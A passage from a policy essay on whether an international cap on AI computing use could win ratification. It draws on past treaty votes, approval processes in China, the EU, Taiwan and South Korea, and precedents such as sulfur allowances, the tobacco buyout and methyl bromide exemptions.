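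The government planned to maintain its nuclear weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. The directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that this program was going well but that they couldn't yet guarantee it would replace testing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty anyway, but an unsure senator could cite the directors' testimony as a reason to vote against it.

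Opponents also argued that Russia or China could cheat. The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and a country might hide a smaller test or muffle it in an underground cavern. Supporters replied that such small tests would have little military use, and that the treaty would add monitoring stations and on-site inspections. The treaty couldn't take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear technology ratified it, and only 26 had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*.

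Politics also hurt the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to act on it for two years. Then Lott, who opposed it, scheduled a vote at short notice, the American Institute of Physics reported (AIP 1999). Supporters tried to postpone the vote once they saw they would lose. Some opponents refused because the United States would still have been obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it remained unratified, as an article in the Congressional Record pointed out. Only four Republicans voted yes, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

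Clinton's recent impeachment had deepened Republicans' distrust of him, and one newspaper commentator thought this distrust hurt the test ban treaty as much as its technical flaws did. The treaty failed despite public support. Senator Joe Biden cited a poll in which 82% favored it and 14% opposed it, though the treaty's supporters had encouraged the poll.

A serving cap resembles the test ban more than the chemical weapons treaty in that the United States would be limiting something it wants to keep using. Cheating could also be harder to detect than under the test ban, because even a small nuclear explosion shakes the ground, while a hidden data center is detectable mainly through its chip purchases, electricity use and heat.

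### Does a substitute decide the vote?

The explanation based on substitutes fits Montreal and Kigali well. In 1997, most companies that produced or burned fossil fuels had no comparable substitute to sell. A few companies, including Enron, which sold natural gas, expected to profit from Kyoto, but more expected to lose. The laboratories did not fully trust any substitute for nuclear testing, and the test ban carried no trade penalty.

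The chemical weapons treaty passed even though companies had no substitute. Its trade restrictions gave them enough reason to support it. A better explanation than the availability of substitutes is that a treaty's chances improve when the leading companies expect to earn more with the United States inside it than outside.

Trade penalties put pressure on the Senate only if the treaty can operate without the United States, as the chemical weapons treaty and the Kigali Amendment could. The State Department thought the Montreal Protocol could not take effect without American ratification, so the protocol's trade rules mattered to DuPont mainly because they stopped rivals from moving production to countries outside the treaty. A serving cap would be in a similar position to Montreal, because other countries could hardly run one while the United States, which has the most AI computing power,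 stayed out. Trade penalties might persuade smaller countries to join, but they would give American companies little reason to lobby the Senate.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues instead, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, that the United States joined the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of each treaty's costs and benefits to Americans. Officials estimated in the 1980s that ozone loss would cause over five million additional American deaths from skin cancer by 2165, so the Montreal cuts would have been worthwhile even if no other country made them. Influential studies of Kyoto found that it would cost Americans far more than they gained.

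The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national totals don't reliably predict what politicians do. Olson's theory of lobbying supports this objection. The two treaties can't settle the dispute because national benefits and the leading companies' interests favored the same outcome in both. The two could conflict on AI. A cap that prevented a catastrophe would have enormous benefits, but Nvidia would still lose most of its sales.

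Five votes are too few to test an explanation with several conditions, especially when the explanation comes from one of them. These well-known votes were also chosen in hindsight, and they leave out treaties that never reached the floor. The Law of the Sea Convention had the support of the Navy and much of the oil and shipping industries, but by 2012, 34 Republican senators had said they opposed it, and it never got a vote. A treaty on the rights of disabled people failed 61 to 38 in December 2012, although it was modeled on American law and would have cost American companies almost nothing.

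Party politics matters more now than in 1988, when no senator voted against the Montreal Protocol. About 53% of voting Republicans supported the chemical weapons treaty, 7% the test ban and 44% the Kigali Amendment. Applied to the 44 Republicans in the next Senate, those shares would give 23, 3 and 19 votes. If every Democrat voted yes, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes. An AI treaty could therefore pass with less Republican support than Kigali had, but the affected industry supported Kigali, and it required no new law.

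### Is there a substitute for AI serving?

A cap on computation would favor developers with good small models. Suppose a large model uses one unit of computation for a task that sells for $1, while a smaller model uses a tenth of a unit and does the task well enough for it to sell for 30 cents. If customers wanted 1,000 such tasks, a developer with permits for 100 units could earn $100 with the large model or $300 with the small one.

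DuPont needed a treaty because its substitute was more expensive than CFCs. Small models are cheaper, so developers can already sell them without a treaty. Anyone can also copy and run many of them, which keeps profits low. And if the aim is to prevent dangerous AI, replacing large models with small ones that can do the same dangerous work doesn't help, much as HFCs solved the ozone problem but added to global warming.

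A developer selling certified models would be in a position closer to DuPont's. It could pay for extensive safety tests and then charge more, provided the law kept uncertified rivals off the market. Anthropic or OpenAI might welcome such a law, since open models would otherwise take many of their customers if they slowed down. However, the law would restrict which models companies may run, without limiting how much they run them. The Montreal Protocol similarly limited CFCs without limiting how many refrigerators people could buy. A cap on all serving is more like a limit on refrigeration.

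Chipmakers might also sell a substitute: chips that let inspectors confirm how they are being used. If a treaty froze the world's stock of chips but required owners to replace all of them with such chips within four years, chipmakers would sell an average of 25 new chips a year for every 100 in use. In the earlier example of a stock that had been doubling every year, that is more than the about 3 they would sell in the first year of an ordinary freeze, but far fewer than the 103 they would sell without a freeze. Sales would fall again once all the chips had been replaced.

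Nvidia would therefore prefer a treaty with mandatory replacement to one without it, but would still have good reason to oppose both. DuPont could be more flexible because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, whereas data centers bring in 93% of Nvidia's.

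## How would approval go in China, Europe and the chip-exporting economies?

A serving cap that won 67 votes in the Senate would still need approval abroad. China matters most because its AI industry is second only to America's. The European Union (EU), Taiwan and South Korea have fewer leading models, but they supply the most advanced chips or the machines that make them, so a cap would be hard to run without their cooperation.

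| Economy | Who must approve | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|
| China | The legislature's Standing Committee, after Party leaders agree | Chip and cloud companies, provinces with data centers |
| European Union | The Council and Parliament, and possibly all 27 members | Business users, chip-equipment maker ASML |
| Taiwan | The legislature, if Taiwan can take part at all | TSMC and makers of AI servers |
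| South Korea | The National Assembly | Samsung and SK Hynix |

### Who decides in China

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. It has about 170 members and usually meets every two months. The State Council, China's cabinet, submits the treaty, and more than half of all committee members must vote for it. Members nearly always approve, because the Communist Party picks them and its leaders have already decided.

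The Standing Committee did surprise the government in April 1999, when a bill to replace road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short. The bill passed that October, but the tax took effect only in 2009, after delays over oil prices and resistance from officials who depended on the fees. China could likewise approve a serving cap easily but enforce it slowly.

Chinese ministries and provinces bargain before the leaders decide. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg explained in *Policy Making in China* (1988) that many have equal rank and can't give each other orders, so a policy often advances only when each gets something. Xi Jinping has since gathered much more power at the top, so a ministry would find it hard to stop a treaty he wanted.

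China's planning ministries would have the clearest reason to object. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A tight cap on serving would contradict this plan, whereas a limit on training would leave much of it intact.

Chinese provinces have spent heavily on data centers. In 2022 the government named eight regions as national computing hubs, including poorer ones such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia that hoped to turn cheap power into tax revenue. Many provinces built too much. In March 2025, *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of new capacity was idle, though demand has grown a lot since then. Officials with half-empty sites would get few permits if allocation depended on past use. They might even support the cap if it depended on installed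 capacity, because they could sell the permits they didn't need.

The cap would hurt Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the chipmaker Huawei in much the same way as their American counterparts. They can lobby ministries in private, but they can't pay for election campaigns or expect a court to overturn the cap. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from going public two days before its shares were due to start trading.

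China has also shut down a large computing industry before. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from nearly half that spring to zero in July, but that covert miners had brought it back above 20% by September. Beijing can evidently act against an industry quickly, but has trouble enforcing a ban. It also had little use for Bitcoin, whereas it wants more AI.

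Concern about jobs and political control could make some Chinese officials favor limits. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao 2026) describes an essay in which China's minister of state security lists six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. But China has more direct remedies than a cap, and it already regulates what chatbots may say. In a case that Beijing's labor authorities publicized in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company could not dismiss a map-data worker just because AI had taken over the job.

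### Would a cap cost China less, or more?

Chinese companies already can't get all the chips they want, so they might lose little under a cap. The most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under American licenses is the H200. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on the chips they rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

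Suppose the United States now serves 80 units of computation and China serves 20. Without a freeze, American serving would double to 160. China's loss from a freeze at today's levels depends on how fast its own chip industry grows.

| China's chip supply | China's serving without a freeze | China's share without a freeze | China's loss from a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays tight | 30 | 16% | 10 |
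| Catches up | 80 | 33% | 60 |

A freeze would hold China's share at 20% whether or not its chipmakers catch up. If they don't and chips stay scarce, China gives up 10 units while the United States gives up 80, and China's share is higher than it would be without a freeze. If they do, China gives up 60 units and stays in a weak position that it could otherwise have left.

Chinese leaders seem to be prioritizing domestic chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack". A government that cared only about serving as much AI as possible next year would probably buy more. Bessent also said China is many years behind in chips, but he was defending the American restrictions at the time.

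China could ask for a larger share as a condition of joining. An equal split would give each country 50 units, and a split by population would give China about 80. Senators who objected to easy terms for China in the Kigali Amendment would be unlikely to accept either split.

They would also have a security argument. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower both stop developing more advanced AI. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months of secret development to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, although the six-month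 lag is close to the real one. American models lead Chinese ones by seven months, according to Finke.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The May meeting produced new channels for consultation, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered their promise uncertain.

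The September summit added a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. It isn't clear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's one-page statement had few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The summit produced no binding agreement on AI, so neither legislature had anything to ratify.

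In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He applied this once to "any military decisions" and once only to major operations. A drone that picks its own target might break only the first version of the promise. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

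It extends a narrower promise from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Promises like these carry little political risk at home because they don't take chips from companies or admit inspectors. They show that the two governments can agree on something about AI while competing over it, but not that either would accept a serving cap. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

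Chinese officials say they want common rules with the United States. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called in October for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, wants them to install "guardrails and brakes" together.

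Beijing dismissed the calls from American AI executives to slow down. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, the state adviser Gao Wen said that "development is paramount" and that regulation should make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). Experts in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) think that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China.

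These people were mostly rejecting a slowdown in new models. They might object more to a serving cap, because it would also restrict the spread of AI that the government is promoting. China has AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Under a tight cap, Chinese companies might have to choose between customers in those countries and customers at home.

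### Europe's two routes to approval

In the EU, the Commission would negotiate the treaty. At least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, would normally have to approve it in the Council. The European Parliament would also have to consent, by a majority of votes cast.

The European Parliament sometimes rejects treaties. In 2012 it voted 478 to 39 against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, although the EU and 22 of its members had signed it. Protesters across Europe had feared that the treaty would lead to policing of the internet. Users who feared losing their chatbots could put similar pressure on Parliament.

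National parliaments must vote too if a treaty covers powers that member states have kept. The EU already regulates commercial AI, so a cap limited to commercial serving might need approval only at the EU level. But national security remains with the member states, so a treaty that let inspectors count military chips would almost certainly need ratification by all 27. In Belgium, regional parliaments must also approve some treaties, and Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, held up the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada in 2016. The EU has applied most of that agreement provisionally since 2017, but France and several other members still hadn't ratified it years later. Such delays would be a particular problem for a cap set as a fixed number, because AI use would keep growing in the meantime.

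In Europe, the main losers would be AI customers. About 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, so American companies could collect much of the scarcity rent that Europeans paid. The EU could keep more of that rent by auctioning permits for data centers on its territory, but this wouldn't capture the rent on services that Europeans buy from data centers elsewhere.

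Countries that host data centers have mixed interests. Data centers used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, so some households there might welcome a limit. But the EU wants to at least triple its data center capacity within five to seven years, and a freeze would stop that expansion while the EU was still far behind the United States.

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Chipmakers buy more of these machines mainly when they want to produce more chips. If a freeze cut AI chip production by five-sixths, chipmakers would already own more machines than they needed for AI chips, and ASML's orders for that use could fall to almost nothing. ASML would still supply makers of phone and computer chips, and it earns about a quarter of its revenue from servicing and upgrading machines already sold. It is also the largest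 shareholder in Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

The Netherlands can't protect ASML by itself in an ordinary Council vote, because blocking takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. The Netherlands, Germany, France and Ireland could do it, with about 39% between them. If every member had to ratify, the Dutch parliament could block ratification alone.

The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has supported both caution and growth. In 2023 she quoted the statement on extinction risk that Amodei and Altman had signed. In 2025 she announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI investment, and the EU has since delayed parts of its AI Act. EU governments would probably accept a limit on the most dangerous training much more readily than one on everyday use.

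### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's economy depends more on AI than any other discussed here. Its exports rose by about 35% in 2025, to roughly $640 billion. About three-quarters of those exports were electronic parts and computing equipment, including chips and AI servers. The economy grew by more than 8%, its fastest rate in 15 years. If a freeze cut electronics exports by a quarter, and imported parts make up half of their value, Taiwan would lose about $60 billion in income, nearly 7% of its GDP.

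Many Taiwanese also think that the world's need for their chips discourages China from attacking them. In their view, a treaty that reduced this need would threaten their security as well as their income.

Taiwan probably couldn't join the treaty as a state. It lost its UN seat in 1971, only about a dozen countries recognize it, and China would object to any text that treated it as a country. But the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan isn't a member, under an arrangement that involves the United States. Taiwan also followed the Montreal Protocol's limits without being a party, partly to avoid trade restrictions. A similar arrangement could let inspectors count the chips that leave TSMC's factories.

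Taiwan's legislature, where opposition parties hold a majority, might still have to approve the agreement. In 2014 students occupied the chamber for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China, which the legislature never approved. Legislators would find it very hard to accept the US–China council in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because it would give China a vote on Taiwan's largest industry.

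Approval would be easier in South Korea. Important treaties need a simple majority in the National Assembly, and President Lee Jae-myung's party has one until the 2028 election. Chips made up about 24% of exports in 2025, and memory for AI has become the most profitable kind. In January 2026 the central bank's governor said the year's growth forecast of 1.8% would be 1.4% without the information technology sector. So the economy would still grow without the AI boom, but slowly.

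Samsung and SK Hynix could sell more memory for phones and computers under a cap. But AI has pushed up the price of ordinary memory by using so much production capacity, so a cap would reduce what they earn on those sales too. President Lee wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, which is much closer to a limit on training than to a limit on serving.

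### How one country's vote affects another's

A government will concede less if it doubts that the other side will ratify. Suppose a treaty is worth 16 to China if the United States also ratifies it and nothing otherwise, and that by joining China loses 10 in AI services and disclosed secrets. If China has to take the whole loss before the Senate votes, the deal is worthwhile only if the chance of American approval is above 62.5%. If it can put off 6 of the 10 until after approval, the threshold falls to 40%.

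China has good reasons for doubt. Its state media reported in September that Trump wanted to keep "leading China in AI" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). The nuclear test ban is another reason. China signed it in 1996 but has never ratified it, and the US Senate's rejection in 1999 made waiting easy to justify. Russia ratified the ban in 2000, then withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

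Countries can reduce the risk by joining at the same time. On September 3, 2016, the Standing Committee ratified the Paris Agreement on climate change, and Xi and President Obama formally joined that day. But Obama had joined without a Senate vote, and Trump announced the next year that the United States would leave. Chinese negotiators might therefore insist that the Senate or Congress approve a serving cap.

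When one country refuses to ratify, another can also demand more for its consent. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by enough rich countries to cover at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions. Once the United States, with 36%, stayed out, the treaty couldn't reach that threshold without Russia's 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. If a serving cap couldn't work without Taiwan's factories or ASML's machines, the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could bargain in the same way.

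Even an approved agreement might not last long. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster and faster. In the main example, cooperation becomes unsustainable after nearly 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Freezing the total stock of chips should delay the breakdown, which gives governments a reason to limit more than training. A cap that left extra chips idle wouldn't help much, because a cheating government could switch them on.

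Domestic opposition can help a negotiator, as Putnam's theory predicts. The United States and South Korea signed a trade agreement in 2007, but Congress wouldn't approve it. In 2010 South Korea agreed to let the United States keep its tariff on Korean cars for longer, in return for smaller American concessions, and Congress approved the agreement the next year. American negotiators could similarly tell China that an equal split of AI serving would never get the 67 votes it needs in the Senate.

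The tactic works less often than this example suggests. The case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, found that negotiators seldom tried to limit what they could agree to and usually gained little when they did. China's negotiators would have particular trouble, since nobody would believe that the Standing Committee might overrule Xi. And if American negotiators make the Senate sound too hostile, China may conclude that offering anything is pointless.

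## Could the terms of a cap win over its losers, and would it be carried out?

Governments can also win votes at home by changing who bears the burden of a serving cap. The implementing law could give permits to the companies most likely to fight it, send money to households and workers, exempt hospitals, or phase the cap in slowly. Each concession either uses money that could have gone to someone else or leaves some computing power outside the limit. Even after winning enough votes to pass the cap, a government may fail to enforce it.

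### Dividing the rent

The earlier example was a 20% cut with an elasticity of 0.5. For every 100 that customers used to spend on AI, that cap creates a rent of 45 and leaves customers 50 worse off. Suppose suppliers (AI companies and the owners of their chips) must also keep paying 20 for the fifth of their capacity that now stands idle. Who gains on net depends on how the government hands out the permits.

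| What the government does with the permits | Suppliers | Customers | Workers and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives them all to existing suppliers | +25 | −50 | 0 |
| Auctions them all and pays the money to customers | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| Gives away permits worth 20, auctions the rest, and pays 20 to customers and 5 to workers | 0 | −30 | +5 |

Each row adds up to a loss of 25, because dividing the rent differently cannot recover the cost of idle capacity or replace the services customers go without. Supporters have to persuade legislators that the cap's benefits are worth at least that much.

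Free permits win over the best-organized opponents without loosening the limit, since the total stays the same. In the third row, giving away less than half of the permits is enough to leave suppliers no worse off. That share depends heavily on the elasticity, though. If the elasticity is 2, the whole rent is only 9, which is less than the cost of the idle capacity.

An auction lets the government compensate users, but equal payments to every household would leave many of them worse off. Suppose one person spends $240 a year on a chatbot and a neighbor spends nothing. The cap costs the subscriber about $120, and the auction raises $108. If the government splits the money equally between them, the neighbor gains $54 and the subscriber is still $66 worse off. Equal payments buy the support of people who use little AI, many of whom may already want a cap. A rebate for each question would reach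 heavier users, but it would also encourage them to ask more, which would push the price up again.

Neither method helps chipmakers much, since they lose sales of new capacity and have little use for permits. The rent is also too small to compensate them. If all AI companies together had three times Anthropic's revenue, they would take in about $51 billion a quarter, and the rent, at 45% of that, would be $23 billion. A freeze on chips could cost Nvidia alone about $67 billion a quarter in gross profit. Giving Nvidia the entire rent would cover only about a third of its loss and leave nothing for users or workers. The rent would grow if demand kept rising under a freeze, but much of that money would arrive years after Nvidia's orders had collapsed.

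### How free permits helped pass the acid rain law

In 1990, Congress capped power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and gave the plants their emission allowances for free. Most sulfur dioxide came from coal-fired plants, and legislators from coal and car-making states had blocked new limits through the 1980s. The Clean Air Act amendments set the cap at about half of the plants' 1980 emissions. Each plant received allowances based mostly on its past fuel use, and each allowance permitted one ton. A plant that emitted less could sell the allowances it didn't need.

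Congress expected the sulfur dioxide allowances created by the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments to be worth about $5 billion a year, according to *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee). Power companies got nearly all of them free. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held back 2.8% for an annual auction but returned the proceeds to the companies. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) suggests that power companies and their customers' representatives would have strongly opposed auctioning all the allowances. The Senate passed the amendments by 89 to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

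Legislators kept asking for extra allowances for plants in their own states, and the law ended up with about 30 rules for dividing the allowances. But it also contained a "ratchet" that scaled nearly everyone's allowances down until the total fit under the cap. When the EPA calculated the totals in 1992, the ratchet reduced these allowances by about 9.6%. A serving cap could use the same device, so that extra permits for one cloud company would reduce the others' permits.

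Free permits would be harder to defend for AI companies than for power companies. State regulators set power companies' prices according to their costs, so Congress could assume that customers would receive most of the permits' value. No regulator sets chatbot prices, so AI companies could keep that value. In Europe's carbon market, power companies received free permits, charged customers for them anyway and kept the money. Since 2013 most of those companies have had to buy their permits.

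Coal miners got much less than power companies. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed an amendment giving generous aid to miners who lost their jobs because of the law, but the administration opposed it and it failed by one vote. Congress instead authorized $250 million for displaced workers in general. By May 1995 the government had spent less than $29 million. The first emissions cuts had begun only that January, so few miners may have qualified yet. Still, a construction union offered similar aid in return for supporting a serving cap would be wise to ask for guaranteed payments.

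### What the tobacco buyout paid for

Tobacco farmers got that kind of guarantee in 2004, although Congress was ending a limit rather than creating one. For about 65 years, the federal government had supported tobacco prices by restricting how much each farm could sell. The right to sell, called a quota, became an asset that owners could rent out.

Congress abolished tobacco quotas and paid their owners $7 a pound and active growers $3 a pound (Womach 2005, *Tobacco Quota Buyout*). A farmer who owned a quota of 10,000 pounds and grew the tobacco would receive $100,000 over ten years. The payments totaled about $9.6 billion, funded by a levy on tobacco companies equal to about 5 cents per pack of cigarettes.

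Farmers had good reason to insist on the money. Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra (2009), in *The Post-Buyout Experience*, found that tobacco prices fell by about 20% and the number of tobacco farms fell by more than half in the year after the buyout. The government used existing quota records to calculate the payments, so farmers didn't have to prove their losses. It could similarly pay construction workers a fixed sum for each hour that payroll records show they spent building data centers. Chipmakers would want far more, since the whole tobacco buyout cost less than Nvidia earns in two weeks.

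Free permits can also become expensive to withdraw if holders regard them as property, as happened with tobacco. By the time of the buyout, about 359,000 of the 416,000 quota owners didn't grow tobacco themselves, yet Congress paid them to give up their rights. The sulfur law avoided this by stating that Congress could cancel allowances without compensation. A serving cap would need the same clause, though it would make the permits less attractive to the companies whose support Congress wanted.

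### Phase-ins, exemptions and expiry dates

A phase-in wins support from customers, who lose nothing at first, and from companies with half-finished data centers. The sulfur law gave the dirtiest plants just over four years to prepare and most others about nine. AI serving grows too fast for such a schedule. If it doubles every year, it will be 16 times as large after four years, and returning to today's level would then require a 94% cut.

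A better phase-in might let serving grow by 50% in the first year, 25% in the second, and not at all after that. Customers would have more time to adapt, but the final level would be almost twice today's. The law should probably not copy the sulfur program's rule that let companies save unused allowances for later years. An AI company could save its allowances for a year and then use them on one enormous computation, which is what many supporters of a limit fear most.

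Exempting medicine would win over hospitals, drug companies and patients, and take away opponents' most sympathetic examples. If medical use still counts toward the total, other customers get less. If it doesn't count, the cap weakens every year as medical use grows. Suppose the cap allows 80 units and exempt medical use starts at 10 and doubles annually. In three years medical use reaches 80 units, bringing total serving to 160. An insurer might also describe its claims software as medical to qualify for the exemption.

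An exemption for small firms would help start-ups, but a large company could split its business among many small firms to qualify. To prevent this, the law would have to base the exemption on the combined computing power of all firms with the same owner, and of resellers that depend on the same supplier.

An expiry date appeals to senators who worry that a badly designed cap would last forever, but it also makes the cap much easier to end. Opponents normally need 60 senators to bring a repeal to a vote, whereas 41 can block the renewal of a cap that is about to expire. Companies that expected this would keep their idle chips and unfinished buildings ready for the day the limit lapsed. Congress could instead require a review every two years and let the cap continue unless it votes for a change.

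### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained why companies sometimes support rules that restrict their industry. In parts of the United States, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked these laws because they profited from having no legal competition that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

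In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argues that social regulation lasts when both groups want it. The bootleggers pay for political influence, and the Baptists watch whether the government enforces the rule. Under a serving cap, AI safety campaigners would be the Baptists, and a cloud company with free permits could be a bootlegger. This alliance might be the most realistic way to get the votes, because campaigners can't match the industry's money.

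Such an alliance could also produce a bad law. Bootleggers wanted to close the legal bars but had no interest in making people drink less. Likewise, a large AI company gains more from a licensing rule that excludes rivals than from one that limits its own sales. If companies help write the details, the cap may be too high to limit anyone, while newcomers face expensive requirements. Yandle treats easier rules for existing businesses as a sign of such an alliance.

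Allocating permits by past use would entrench the largest companies, because they may gain more by keeping a permit from a competitor than by selling it. Suppose a permit earns its owner 10 and a newcomer offers 15 for it, but the newcomer's better model would take customers worth another 8. The owner will refuse, since selling would lose it 18 in exchange for 15. Independent power producers similarly feared in 1990 that established companies would hoard sulfur allowances, and the EPA's small annual auction was meant to reassure them. A serving cap could auction a much larger share of permits, or let free permits expire after a few years, but the established companies would then have less reason to support it.

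Campaigners also can't be sure that Congress will keep the part of the bargain they wanted. Health advocates and Philip Morris joined the tobacco farmers' campaign because they wanted the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco. Womach reports that the Senate included this power in its version of the bill, but the final law had only the buyout. The agency didn't get the power until 2009. Congress could likewise pass a serving cap that keeps the companies' permits but drops the inspections its supporters wanted.

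### Exemptions that outlasted a ban

Farmers injected methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, into soil to kill pests. Its history shows how a country can approve a limit and then spend years making exceptions. Countries added the chemical to the Montreal Protocol in 1992, and the EPA ordered a complete phaseout by 2001. In October 1998 Congress used a large spending bill to bar the agency from ending production before 2005, which by then was the agreed international deadline for rich countries. The Federal Register (2015) sets out this history.

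The treaty allowed exemptions after 2005 for "critical uses". A use qualified if losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption" and growers had no feasible alternative. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed the exemptions, says governments had expected tiny exceptions. But in 2005 the United States received exemptions equal to 37% of its 1991 use, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) lists 2,223 tonnes for American tomato fields, 1,523 tonnes for strawberry fields and 132 tonnes for turfgrass. NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* estimates that the United States accounted for about 90% of all exemptions in those years.

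The need was less urgent than it appears from these amounts. At the end of 2004, US companies still held 12,994 tonnes made or imported earlier, according to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. That was more than the roughly 9,400 tonnes authorized for all of 2005. Not all of it would have been available to the growers who wanted it, but it could have replaced much of the new production.

Millers argued that a ban on methyl bromide would move jobs to poorer countries that could keep using it until 2015, Inter Press Service reported. California's strawberry growers faced this kind of competition from Mexico, but their yields, exports, revenue and market share all rose as they used less of the chemical, contrary to the industry's forecasts, according to *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012). AI companies might also exaggerate their losses from a cap, though data centers can move abroad much more easily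 than strawberry farms.

The exemptions shrank to 16.7% of 1991 use in 2009 and 2.2% in 2013, and by 2016 only strawberry fields and cured pork still qualified. Other countries had to approve each American request, and growers had to apply again every year. Even so, the exemptions from 2005 to 2013 added up to about 1.6 times the country's total use in 1991. Growers' alternatives improved each year, which gradually weakened their case for exemptions. AI users, by contrast, would probably argue that their need for computing power keeps growing.

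### A postponed deadline in Europe

A government can also keep a rule but postpone it. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament voted for changes that June. The Council gave its final approval about five weeks before the deadline (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Most high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, and the rest from August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

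The EU postponed only some of the law's duties. Since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI, which costs far less than documenting and testing a high-risk system. The policy professor Philip Haynes explains in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes also eased some duties for smaller organizations and extended the law's bans to AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

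Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and complains that the EU only bought time by delaying them without changing what they require. If so, the same companies will have a reason to ask for another delay in 2027. They also had a practical argument for the first delay, which was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would help companies show compliance. A serving cap would also need standards, in its case for counting computing power, and most of the engineers who know how to write them work for the industry.

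A delay of 16 months would do more damage to a serving cap. If serving doubles every year, it grows about two and a half times in 16 months, so a cap set at 80% of current use would then require a cut of 68% instead of 20%.

### The TikTok law

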